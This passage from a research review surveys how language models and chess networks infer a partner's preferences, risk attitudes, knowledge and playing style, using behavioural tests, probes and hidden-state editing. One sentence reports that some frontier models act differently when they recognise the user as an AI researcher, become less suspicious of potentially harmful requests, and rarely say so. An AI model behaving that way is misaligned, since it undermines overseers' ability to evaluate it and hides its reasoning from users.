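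Gemma trained on the guesses also did better when the user's choices were more informative, while untrained Gemma did not. A choice between two flights that differ only in price gives direct evidence of how the user feels about price, whereas a choice between flights that differ in everything is harder to interpret. The trained model's performance levelled off for the most informative choices, where the Bayesian Assistant was almost perfect.

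The training examples for the flight task covered all 624 users, so a high score shows that a model can apply what it learned to new flights, but not that it can handle a new kind of partner. The tests in other domains are better evidence of whether it can. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance to the centre, price, rating and amenities as the features. The shopping task instead uses descriptions of real products, and each simulated shopper has goals such as a machine-washable shirt or running shoes with laces. Nobody has an exact Bayesian adviser for a task like this, because the space of possible preferences is too large to write down.

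Training Gemma only on flights raised its accuracy in the last round of shopping from 54 to 73 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when it trained directly on shopping. The advantage of training on guesses rather than correct answers was smaller here than in the other tasks, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant. Even so, a model that learned to update on an artificial problem could apply some of that ability to a problem its trainers could not solve exactly.

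### Asking the model what it believes about the user

If an adviser can describe its model of the partner, the partner has a chance to correct it. Qiu and colleagues tested whether such descriptions were accurate. After each round, the user asked the model to rate their preference for each feature, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" The researchers then used the ratings to calculate the best flight, as the Bayesian Assistant does, and checked whether it was the one the user wanted.

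For most of the untrained models, choosing a flight from the model's description of the user worked better than asking the model for a recommendation. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 51 to 57 per cent and GPT-4.1 Mini from 42 to 50. These models could state information about the user that they did not fully use in their recommendations. In simple tasks, a developer could therefore have the model describe the user and leave the choice of flight to ordinary software.

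The models' stated beliefs did not always match their recommendations. Untrained Gemma's stated beliefs pointed to the flight it recommended only 46 per cent of the time. Training on the Bayesian guesses raised that to 81 per cent. Qwen 2.5 7B's recommendations improved to 68 per cent after training, but its ratings remained almost useless, at 36 per cent. A user who read those ratings would learn very little about why Qwen recommended one flight over another, and correcting them might not change its advice.

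The method could also miss part of what a model has inferred, because its questions cover one feature at a time. The answers can't capture a belief such as "this user cares about either price or time, but not both". Researchers can look for such beliefs by probing the model's internal activity, which doesn't rely on the model's own description.

### Risk aversion and disappointment aversion

The flight task reveals nothing about risk tolerance, because a flight's features are certain once it is booked. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) studied risk by simulating investors. In each round, an investor has a budget of 100 to spend on two assets at different prices. A coin toss decides which asset pays, and the payoff is the number of units the investor holds of that asset. An investor who cares only about the average payoff spends everything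 on the cheaper asset, while a cautious one buys some of each.

Two numbers describe each investor: risk aversion and disappointment aversion. Risk aversion sets how quickly the value of extra winnings falls. The cautious partner in the earlier example, whose utility was the square root of points, has a risk aversion of 0.5. Disappointment aversion gives extra weight to the worse of the two outcomes. When it is zero, both outcomes count equally. At 0.5, the worse outcome gets 60 per cent of the weight, and below zero the better outcome gets more weight.

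The two traits can be told apart because they respond differently to prices. For a disappointment-averse investor, the best purchase follows this rule whenever the price ratio (the dearer price divided by the cheaper) is above 1 + disappointment aversion:

units of cheaper asset / units of dearer asset = (price ratio / (1 + disappointment aversion))^(1 / risk aversion)

When the price ratio is below that threshold, the investor buys equal amounts of both assets. Suppose the prices are 3 and 6. An investor with a risk aversion of 0.5 and no disappointment aversion buys four times as much of the cheaper asset, or about 22 units and 6. With a disappointment aversion of 0.5, the same investor buys about 16 and 9. If the prices are 5 and 6, the investor without disappointment aversion still buys more of the cheaper asset, while the disappointment-averse one buys equal amounts. So choices at sufficiently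 varied prices can identify both traits if the investor makes no errors.

Kim and colleagues showed each language model 1, 5, 25 or 125 of an investor's choices without mentioning the formula. The model then recommended purchases for 25 new pairs of prices, so copying past choices wouldn't be enough. The researchers measured how far the recommendations were from the best ones. They also fitted the formula to the recommendations to see what kind of investor those recommendations would have suited.

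For an investor with roughly average preferences, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5 per cent of the best ones after five choices, and the next 120 choices brought no improvement. With more choices, the risk aversion implied by its recommendations moved towards the true value, but the implied disappointment aversion stayed at zero. Across the whole range of investors, more data helped GPT-5 recover risk aversion mainly when it was high, and disappointment aversion mainly when it was extreme.

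Some of GPT-5's errors look like the result of simple rules. In one case, it was given a single purchase, which was almost entirely asset A when A cost less than a third as much as B. It then recommended almost nothing but A, even at prices where A was much more expensive than B. None of the simulated investors would want that, since the two assets are equally likely to pay. When given 125 choices by another investor, who was nearly indifferent to risk, GPT-5 recommended about the same number of units of each asset at every price. That investor should usually have bought far more of the cheaper one.

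Gemini 2.5 improved mainly for investors with strong disappointment aversion, and its recommendations for many others got worse as it saw more choices. Claude Opus 4.1 improved on both traits across most of the range, as did three standard machine-learning methods that learned from the same choices. This shows that the choices contained information GPT-5 missed. Kim and colleagues suggest checking a language model against simple methods like these, and asking the client more questions when the model's inferences look unreliable.

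The detailed comparisons can mislead. Most of them report how much a model's error shrank between 5 and 125 choices, so a model that was nearly right from the start can look the same as one that never learned. The fitted preferences can also mislead when the recommendations don't follow the formula at all. For one investor who slightly overweighted good outcomes, GPT-5 roughly reproduced the pattern of choices, but the fit implied an aversion to disappointment. All three language models date from 2025, so the detailed results may not apply to later ones. But models of the same generation differed greatly in which parts of a person's attitude to risk they could learn, and that finding seems likely to last.

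### Inferring what a learner does not know

A partner may make poor choices because they lack information, and an adviser who works out what is missing can supply it. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested this ability in twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simulated learner moves down a network of points connected by lines and collects the reward at each point it reaches. The learner knows the rewards but only some of the connections, and takes the best path it knows. The model sees the whole network and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection to the learner.

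In an example from the instructions, the learner earns 4 points on a path that ends at a location worth 1. The location just before it also connects to one worth 3. The learner evidently doesn't know about that connection, or they would have used it, and revealing it raises the total to 6. A full Bayesian teacher applies this reasoning to everything the learner might know and reveals the connection with the highest expected gain. A simpler strategy is to ignore the path and reveal the connection that joins the largest rewards. This often works, but the hint is wasted if the learner already knows the connection.

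Most of the models scored close to the Bayesian teacher, which explained their choices better than the reward rule or any other simple strategy did. Human teachers had been more divided in the same task, with some reasoning about the learner and others relying on rewards. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also more mixed.

This result is much better than what the untrained models achieved with flights, but the task is easier in two ways. Each learner appears only once, so a model never has to combine evidence about one partner over several rounds. The instructions also state that the learner took the best path available to them, which gives the model a correct account of how the learner chooses from the start. Several of the teaching models are also newer, so the two studies can't show which difference matters most.

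The researchers then asked the models, before choosing a connection to reveal, to list three that the learner probably didn't know. The same exercise had improved human teaching, and the benefit lasted after the exercise stopped. The models made sensible lists, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. As with the flight models' ratings, describing the partner correctly did not ensure better advice.

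Even the models that chose like the Bayesian teacher may not have inferred anything about the learner's knowledge. Harootonian and colleagues note that a model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut that maps paths and rewards directly to good advice. On many networks, this shortcut would give the same answer as inferring what the learner knows. They propose testing models on networks designed to make shortcuts fail, and on learners who don't plan in the expected way.

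### Good play with a poor model of the opponent

Xie, Zhao and Wilson's *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026) directly tested whether success requires a correct model of the other player. It used repeated hide-and-seek, in which two players choose between two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. The language model played against programs that also learned during the game. The simplest program estimated how often the language model picked each place, while more complex ones also accounted for how it might be learning about them. Because the researchers could see each program's estimates and its probability of choosing each place throughout the game, they could score the language model's moves separately from how accurately it modelled its opponent.

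A model could play better without forecasting its opponent accurately. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves against several opponents. As seeker against one of the complex learners, the model lost an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds before training and gained 2.3 after it. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. A version that had also learned to write out its view of the opponent improved in both roles too. But in a small test on six recorded games, that version's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a forecast of 50 per cent every time.

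A model can play the game well with bad forecasts because it only has to pick the more likely place. Forecasts of 51 and 95 per cent lead to the same move. In many other decisions, the gains and losses are unequal, so the actual probability matters. An adviser with a crude picture of its partner might do well on routine choices, then give bad advice when the stakes change.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from 2026, on recorded games. When it had the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, it had to estimate from the play history what the opponent expected it to do, and in a larger set of games these estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50 per cent. In another test, when the researchers replaced its estimates with the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best move in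 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. Supplying the true beliefs in shuffled order worked much less well, so GPT-5.4 was responding to their content.

GPT-5.4 used correct information well but struggled to infer it from the record, whereas Gemma 2 9B could not make good use of preferences even when it received them. If GPT-5.4's pattern holds for other strong models, telling them about the partner may help more than giving them a longer history. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few dozen recorded games with only two possible moves, and the opponents were trying to win rather than to get help.

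In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the opponent's moves from examples that always stated the opponent's type and settings. When they removed those details at test time, the model's error rose more than fourfold. They then continued training with the details missing from half of the examples. This cut the error on games without the details by about a third, compared with training that always included them. An adviser that will have to infer its partner's traits should therefore train on examples that leave them out.

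### When people replace the simulated users

Fixed preferences make these inferences measurable, but they also remove much of what makes human partners difficult. To test how much this matters, Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people. Each participant rated their preferences for the four flight features, then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The researchers gave these choices to the models and the Bayesian Assistant and had them predict the participant's next choice.

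Every adviser did considerably worse with human participants than the trained models and the Bayesian Assistant had done with simulated users, mainly because people's choices often departed from their stated preferences. Participants chose the flight that best fitted their ratings only 60 per cent of the time, even though they had been told to be consistent. About 40 per cent of participants chose in line with their ratings in at least four of the five rounds, and all the advisers predicted these people's choices better.

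Some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire. Participants could say that they preferred earlier or later departures, but someone who only minds leaving before dawn can't express that on such a scale. Their choices would look inconsistent with their ratings even if their preferences were stable. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from carelessness or a change of mind, because they don't know real participants' true preferences.

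The untrained models did surprisingly well with human users. They were fairly accurate from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in their summary of the research, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This works for most people, who do prefer cheaper flights, but the simulated users were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. When Qiu and colleagues limited the simulated users to preferences that participants had stated, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to about 60 per cent.

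An adviser that has learned nothing about its partner can still look well suited to them if their tastes are close to average. A fair test with people would therefore need to compare it with an adviser that recommends whatever the average person would like. Relying on averages serves people with unusual tastes poorly. Among the simulated users, before Gemma was trained on the Bayesian model's guesses, it did worse the further a user's preferences were from its default assumptions. The training largely removed this effect.

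The trained models kept improving as they saw more of a person's choices, and training on guesses again worked better than training on correct answers. To remove inconsistency from the test, the researchers also had the models predict which new flights would best fit each participant's ratings. Untrained Gemma was the most accurate before it had seen any choices, but it got worse over the rounds, and the version trained on guesses was more accurate by the end.

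With human users, the trained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which had performed best in the simulation. This is probably because the Bayesian Assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so a single careless choice of flight makes it permanently rule out a person's true preferences. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern when they made simulated users choose the wrong flight between 10 and 60 per cent of the time. They see this as an advantage of language models over exact calculation. But a Bayesian adviser with a finite consistency parameter would also tolerate occasional mistakes, and would have made a fairer comparison.

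## What inspection of a model's internals shows

A model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses recommends flights well, but its recommendations alone can't show whether it estimates the user's preferences or has learned a shortcut that leads to the same advice. A shortcut might not work for a new kind of decision, where an estimate of those preferences would still be useful.

Researchers can look for such an estimate inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as how much the user minds a high price. If it predicts well on conversations that the researchers didn't use to fit it, the hidden state contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

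The model may still not use this information, so researchers also need a causal intervention. In patching, they overwrite part of the hidden state with numbers from other conversations, such as ones in which the user clearly disliked stops. If the model relies on its estimate of the user, its recommendation should now suit someone who dislikes stops.

### From good advice to a belief about the user

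Tsvilodub and colleagues used both methods on three versions of Gemma 2 9B: the untrained model, a "Bayes-trained" model that learned from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, and an "answer-trained" model that learned from correct answers. They set four requirements for a Bayesian adviser. It should act like the Bayesian Assistant, represent the same beliefs (probabilities over the user's possible preferences), use those beliefs, and compute its choice from them correctly.

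The Bayes-trained model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84 per cent of the time, and the answer-trained model did so 69 per cent of the time. The untrained model's agreement was close to chance. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's lowest-ranked flight an average probability of 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the answer-trained model. Its recommendations were also more likely to be uncertain in the cases where the Assistant's were.

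The researchers then fitted probes to predict the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs from each model's hidden states. They measured the error as a divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Treating every possible preference as equally likely gives a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77 for the beliefs after four choices, depending on the feature. In both trained models, beliefs became readable from about layers 15 to 25 of 42. At the best layers, the divergence for the Bayes-trained model was 0.25 after four choices and 0.35 after five, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 for the answer-trained model.

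Probes on the untrained model did about as badly as a uniform guess, although that model had read the same conversations. The training must therefore have made the beliefs readable. But the accuracy of the belief read from a model in a given conversation did not predict how closely its recommendation would follow the Bayesian Assistant's, so the probe results do not show whether the models used these beliefs at all.

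For each flight feature, researchers averaged the model's hidden states from the 500 training conversations that gave the strongest evidence that the user liked it, and did the same for dislike. They blended one of these averages in equal parts with the model's hidden states just after the user's fourth choice. The edit covered 33 text positions and eight layers, because editing a single position in a single layer had no effect.

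A model that uses its belief should change its recommendation when the injected belief would change the Bayesian Assistant's, and otherwise keep it. The researchers scored both kinds of case and averaged the two scores, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 50 per cent. The Bayes-trained model scored 77 per cent and the answer-trained model 52 per cent. Injecting random numbers of the same size barely changed the Bayes-trained model's recommendations, so the content of the injected belief mattered. When the injection failed, the model had usually kept its old recommendation, most often when the new belief was close to the old one.

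In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but injecting a different one there had no effect, so a probe can find information that the model isn't using at that point. The answer-trained model's low score is harder to interpret because the researchers chose layers and positions that worked well for the Bayes-trained model, and the answer-trained model might use its beliefs somewhere else.

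They also tested how the Bayes-trained model forms its belief by blocking it from looking back at parts of the conversation. When it had to pass a running estimate from round to round, its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84 to 56 per cent. When it could look back at all the past choices but could not build up an estimate along the way, agreement fell only to 68 per cent. The model therefore seems to work mostly from the whole record each time. If so, an adviser like this would need to see the partner's full play history and could not rely on an impression from earlier sessions.

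### Information that the advice leaves out

The fourth requirement concerns the step from belief to choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the beliefs that the probes had read from each model and entered them into the Bayesian Assistant's own formula for picking a flight. If the formula does much better than the model, the model holds information about the user that its recommendations don't use. The researchers repeated this with two other small models, Llama 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

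| Model | Training | Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant when the formula uses the model's beliefs (per cent) | Gain over the model's own recommendations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 86 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 78 | 9 |
| Llama 8B | Bayesian guesses | 86 | 3 |
| Llama 8B | Correct answers | 82 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 80 | 7 |
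| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 74 | 6 |

The Bayes-trained Gemma's recommendations were about as good as its beliefs allowed. The answer-trained Gemma had worse beliefs and also used them less well. Swapping beliefs between the two models supports this. The answer-trained model's score on the injection test rose from 52 to 61 per cent with the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, still well short of the 77 per cent that the Bayes-trained model scored with its own. The Bayes-trained model fell to 61 per cent when given the answer-trained model's beliefs. The two models may also encode beliefs slightly differently, so some of the remaining gap could come from information lost in the transfer.

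An adviser's recommendations are therefore an unreliable guide to what it has learned about its partner. If it recommends a bad flight because its estimate of the partner is wrong, more evidence or a direct question should help. If the estimate is right but the adviser doesn't use it, more evidence won't help, and the developer needs to change how the adviser uses the estimate when it makes recommendations. A partner who gets generic recommendations also shouldn't assume the adviser has learned nothing about them.

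Tsvilodub and colleagues write that the Bayes-trained model's advantage holds in all three model families. Its recommendations are better and its beliefs are easier to read in all three, but the evidence on how models use those beliefs is weaker. Injecting beliefs had a smaller effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. The answer-trained Qwen also left no more information unused than the Bayes-trained Qwen did, so only two of the three models support the finding that training on correct answers leaves a model with unused knowledge.

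The Bayes-trained Qwen's ratings of the user's preferences were almost useless, yet the beliefs that probes read from its hidden states led to the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant's 80 per cent of the time. Qwen's hidden states contained information about the user that it could not report when asked, and a developer who relied on its answers would have missed it.

### Reading and editing a chatbot's model of its user

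Earlier work looked inside models for information about who the user is rather than what they want. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, fitted probes to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A dashboard beside the chat showed these estimates and let the user change them. Changing an estimate edited the model's hidden states. When 19 people tried the dashboard, the estimates were right 78 per cent of the time after six turns of conversation.

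The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users of each type, and such users tend to reveal their type in what they say. Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, illustrated the problem in a talk, using the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe classes the sender as wealthy, but it may be responding only to the words.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested this on the dashboard's data with a program that used only short sequences of text from each conversation and nothing from inside the chatbot. The program identified the users' attributes with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 to 98 per cent for the published probes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents these attributes. This objection applies less to the flight study, because the same probes found so little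 in an untrained model given the same text.

The flight study also compared each model with an exact Bayesian belief, which nobody has for a real partner. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the model's own answers instead. They give a model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability of each answer. They then compress the model's hidden state at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and add those numbers to the hidden state of a copy that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts the compression and the insertion until the copy gives the same answers as the original. The 128 numbers then encode the model's answers about this user, and researchers can read or change them.

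On Llama 3.1 8B, shifting these numbers towards a different type of user changed 78 per cent of the model's answers about the chosen attribute, while editing the hidden state directly with the same strength changed 21 per cent. Shifting the numbers also worked better on Qwen and OLMo models, by 13 and 23 percentage points. However, the edits on Llama were not very precise, because they also changed 37 per cent of answers about the user's other attributes.

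Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes can learn from messages in which users state their attributes outright. Probes fitted to Llama's hidden states for these messages scored 0.99 (1 is perfect) on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations, compared with 0.70 for probes fitted to natural conversations. An adviser's partner will rarely state their traits outright, so a probe tested only on explicit statements may fail in ordinary use.

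Only about a fifth of what the 128 numbers contained was specific to the individual user, and the rest was common to all users. The average user, as the model represented it, was male, European and middle-income, although the model was not confident about most attributes. The untrained models in the flight task also relied on assumptions about a typical user.

Two of the 13 attributes in this study come close to reasoning style: how sophisticated the user's reasoning is, and whether they prefer anecdotal, intuitive, empirical or theoretical evidence. Risk tolerance is not on the list. Because the researchers chose the attributes, the method can miss anything they didn't include. They describe a 2025 alternative in which Choi and others at the research organisation Transluce train a second language model to give open-ended descriptions of the user from the first model's hidden states.

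A more basic weakness is that the method learns from the model's statements about the user, which can differ from the information the model contains, as Qwen's ratings showed. Holmov and colleagues also measured the effect of their edits mainly on further questions about the user, and give a few examples of changed advice, such as a different film recommendation.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence about advice. They gave five models pairs of conversations that matched except that one contained an indirect clue to the user's demographic group. The strength of an internal signal correlated with how much the recommendations changed, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the clue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. When there were several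 clues, the researchers could not always suppress the influence of one without affecting that of the others, and their success depended on the model and the attribute.

If such edits become precise enough, partners could correct an adviser's model of them directly. In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), people tried a chatbot whose internal state they could shift with a preference slider, for example towards cheaper options, and another that inferred their preference. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a "Latent Mirror", in which users could inspect and change what a model has inferred about their goals and habits over months of use. The Latent Mirror is still only a proposal, and the flight task is far shorter and simpler than months of real use.

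Most of the models in these studies are also far smaller than those that people commonly consult. Outside researchers usually can't see the hidden states of the strongest commercial models, so they have to study behaviour. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User Awareness in Frontier Models* that some of these models act differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, and can, for example, become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. According to Holmov and colleagues' account of that work, the models rarely mention that they have recognised the user, so their replies would not usually reveal it.

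## Reading a player's reasoning style from game records

Chess gives researchers an unusually complete record of how individuals make decisions. The rules determine the legal moves in each position, so an observer knows every option the player had. Engines, programs that play far better than any human, can estimate how good each option was. The website Lichess publishes billions of games by players of all strengths, some of whom have played tens of thousands.

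Most of the systems in this research are neural networks that predict a person's next move from a chess position. They are not language models and can't give advice in words, but they show how much a player's game history reveals about that player, and how long the history has to be.

### From players of one strength to one player

Weakening a strong chess engine does not make it play like a weaker human. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, limited how far ahead the engine Stockfish could look and counted how often it chose the move a person had played. The engine matched 33 to 41 per cent of the human moves, and even its weakest versions predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves.

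The researchers then trained nine versions of a network called Maia to predict human moves. Each version learned from 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating range. (Ratings measure strength from results, and a player with a 200-point advantage should win about three games in four.) Maia correctly predicted 46 to 53 per cent of moves, and each version was most accurate for players close in strength to those it had learned from. Letting Maia search through continuations lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because a search finds moves that people overlook. The versions for the weakest and strongest players chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, so strength alone explains only some of the variation between people.

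McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, tuned Maia to 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games each by continuing its training on each player's own games. They then tested each tuned model on other games by the same player, leaving out each side's first five moves because players repeat their openings. The tuned models predicted moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version of Maia. With only 1,000 games per player, however, tuning made the predictions worse.

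The tuned models can also identify a player. The researchers tested all 400 models on 100 games by one of the players and chose the model that predicted the moves best. This identified the right player 98 per cent of the time. Tuning adds little accuracy, but small advantages add up over many moves. Of the roughly 4,000 moves a player makes in 100 games, a model that is right 55 per cent of the time predicts 2,200, and one that is right 50 per cent of the time predicts 2,000. Luck typically changes either total by only about 30. An adviser could therefore recognise its partner almost perfectly and still be wrong about nearly half of their moves.

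Much of the identifying information is in the openings. Given ten games instead of 100, the models identified the player 86 per cent of the time from all the moves, 47 per cent without each side's first five moves, and 11 per cent without the first fifteen. Random guessing would be right 0.25 per cent of the time. Players often choose and study their openings in advance, so a model that identifies someone this way may have learned what they prepare rather than how they think during a game.

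### Learning from similar players

Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played that many. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement from 5,000 games to about 20 with a system called Maia4All. It builds on Maia-2, a single network that replaced the nine separate versions of Maia. Maia-2 has an embedding for each of 11 rating bands, which is a list of numbers, learned in training, that changes how the network processes a position. Two players in the same band share an embedding, so Maia-2 predicts the same move for both.

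Maia4All gives each player their own embedding. The researchers started with "prototype" players, who had long records and came in equal numbers from every rating band. They initialized each prototype's embedding as a copy of the embedding for that player's band, then trained these embeddings and the rest of the network to predict each prototype's moves.

When a new player arrives, a second network compares their games with those of the prototypes. The new player's embedding starts as an average of the embeddings of the most similar prototypes, with more weight on closer matches. A final round of training fits only this embedding to the new player's moves. Keeping the rest of the network fixed makes it harder for the system to memorise a handful of games instead of learning general habits.

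These are the percentages of moves that the models predicted with and without personalisation:

| Study | Games by the player | Without personalisation | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 |
| Tang and colleagues | About 20 | 51.5 | 53.2 |
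| Tang and colleagues | About 200 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | About 500 | 51.5 | 53.7 |

The two studies tested different players, so their results don't show which method is better. In the table, Maia4All gets most of its benefit from the first 20 games. That benefit depends heavily on the prototypes. When the researchers skipped them and adjusted Maia-2's embedding directly to 20 games, accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points. A new partner's short record is therefore most useful for finding out which well-known players they resemble.

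The gains are small partly because no model could match anywhere near 100 per cent of moves. Tang and colleagues point out that the same person doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Improving the general model can help as much as personalising it. Hanna (2026) reports in *Amadeus* that the latest general model, Maia-3, matches 57.1 per cent of moves, though on a different set of games.

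### Matching moves and matching style

Suppose a player attacks half the time in a certain kind of position and defends the other half. A model that reproduces this mixture, but can't predict which the player will choose in a given game, matches half of their moves. A model that always attacks also matches half, even though it misses the defensive half of the player's style. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, make this kind of objection to move accuracy and propose comparing the overall distribution of moves instead.

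Their method describes each move by the position before and after it, compresses the descriptions into points on a flat map, and divides the map into 225 squares. It then uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how a player's moves and a model's moves are spread over the squares. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For 16 chess champions, two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while sets by two different players differed by at least 0.101.

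The researchers gave each champion an embedding in Maia-2, much as Maia4All does. This raised accuracy only from 45.0 to 45.5 per cent and reduced the average divergence from the champion's games from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding a short search through possible continuations lowered accuracy to 26.3 per cent but reduced the divergence further, to 0.101.

The objection to move accuracy is sound, but the new measure is not yet a convincing replacement. With the search, the model was still about as far from its champion as the two most similar champions were from each other, even though it chose its moves in positions from that champion's own games. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that the search and the compression may also make the distributions look more alike than they are by smoothing out differences. For an adviser, the loss of accuracy matters more, because an adviser needs to know what its partner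 is likely to do in the current position, and this model is wrong about almost three moves in four.

Hanna instead tested whether models of individual players behave like the real players against opponents missing from their training data. The study modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without using the games they had played against each other. Each of the 28 pairs of models then played 10,000 games, which Hanna compared with 1,609 real games. The distance between the simulated and real games is the share of simulated games that would need a different result, or a different opening, for the proportions to match.

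Two ways of personalising the models captured different habits. Giving each player an embedding reduced the distance for game results (wins, draws and losses) from 0.164 to 0.150 but had little effect on openings. Re-ranking the general model's five most likely moves to suit the player reduced the distance for openings from 0.555 to 0.437 but did not reduce it for game results. What an adviser infers about its partner can therefore depend on the method as well as on the game record.

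The improvement in openings seems to reflect individual players. Of the 40,320 ways to match the eight learned styles with the eight players, the correct one gave the closest openings. However, each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games, and Hanna's simulations suggest that these small samples could account for about half of the improvement.

### Separating style from skill and knowledge

A model tuned to one player could be learning only how strong that player is. McIlroy-Young and colleagues checked this with a simple classifier given only how much each of a player's moves had worsened their position. It identified the right player at most 1.4 per cent of the time, so the tuned models must have learned which mistakes a player makes as well as how bad those mistakes are. The researchers also tested the models on blunders alone, defined as moves that reduced the player's chance of winning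 by more than 10 percentage points. The models identified players slightly more often from blunders (98.9 per cent of the time) than from all moves (98.3 per cent).

Strong players make fewer such mistakes and are harder to tell apart. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mixture of Masters* that grandmasters all have a broad repertoire and often choose the same precise moves. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) tuned a network to 14 top players, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.5 percentage points to a gain of 3.2. A play history may therefore reveal less about an expert partner's reasoning style than about an average partner's.

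A predictable mistake also doesn't show what the player knows. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They used probes to read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's hidden states, with about 96 per cent accuracy at every setting. When they retrained only the last layer, which turns the hidden state into a move, the network found the best move 83 per cent of the time at the lowest settings, up from 14 per cent. It had already represented the relevant features of the position but had not used them when imitating a weak player.

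This finding is about Maia-2, and a real beginner may know nothing about the threat, so a developer can't find out what a player knows by looking inside a model that imitates the player. Two partners can make the same blunder, and a model can predict it equally well for both, even if one needs a lesson about that kind of threat and the other knows about it but needs a reminder to check.

### Whether the player wants to change

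Even a perfect prediction of a player's moves would not show what advice they want. Suppose that Nina, playing White, often reaches a position in which both sides have advanced their king's pawn and brought out both knights (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Nc3 Nf6). She then takes Black's pawn on e5 with a knight, although a black knight defends it. This trades a knight, worth about three pawns, for one pawn. Chess engines rate the move as a mistake, and a model tuned to Nina's games will learn to predict it.

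Nina may not notice that the pawn is defended. In that case, the adviser should teach her to check for defenders before she captures. But this move is also a known sacrifice, the Halloween Gambit. White gives up the knight to chase Black's knights with the centre pawns, starting with 5.d4. If Nina plays it because she enjoys the attack, she will want help with attacking and will find a warning about the lost knight useless. Or she may want a higher rating and believe that opponents at her level can't handle the gambit. The adviser should then check how she scores with it and suggest another move if she would do better without it.

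Nina's next moves can help to rule out the first explanation. If she always follows up with 5.d4, she probably meant to sacrifice the knight. The other two explanations predict the same moves, at least until an ambitious player loses often enough to stop playing the gambit. The adviser could ask Nina, as with the sure 40 points.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest using their models to choose mistakes for players to practise on. The best candidates are those to which the tuned model assigns a higher probability than the general model does, because the player tends to make them more often than others do. This is a sensible way to find a player's weaknesses, but it assumes that players want to remove their habits. It would select Nina's gambit whether she had overlooked the defender or loved the attack, and it would favour the gambit more strongly if her taste were more unusual.

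### Language models as observers and coaches

Unlike the networks above, a language model could discuss a player's habits with them. But there does not yet seem to be a sound study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers have a language model describe a person's style from their game records, or coach them using those records, and then check the result with that person. The closest work covers parts of the problem.

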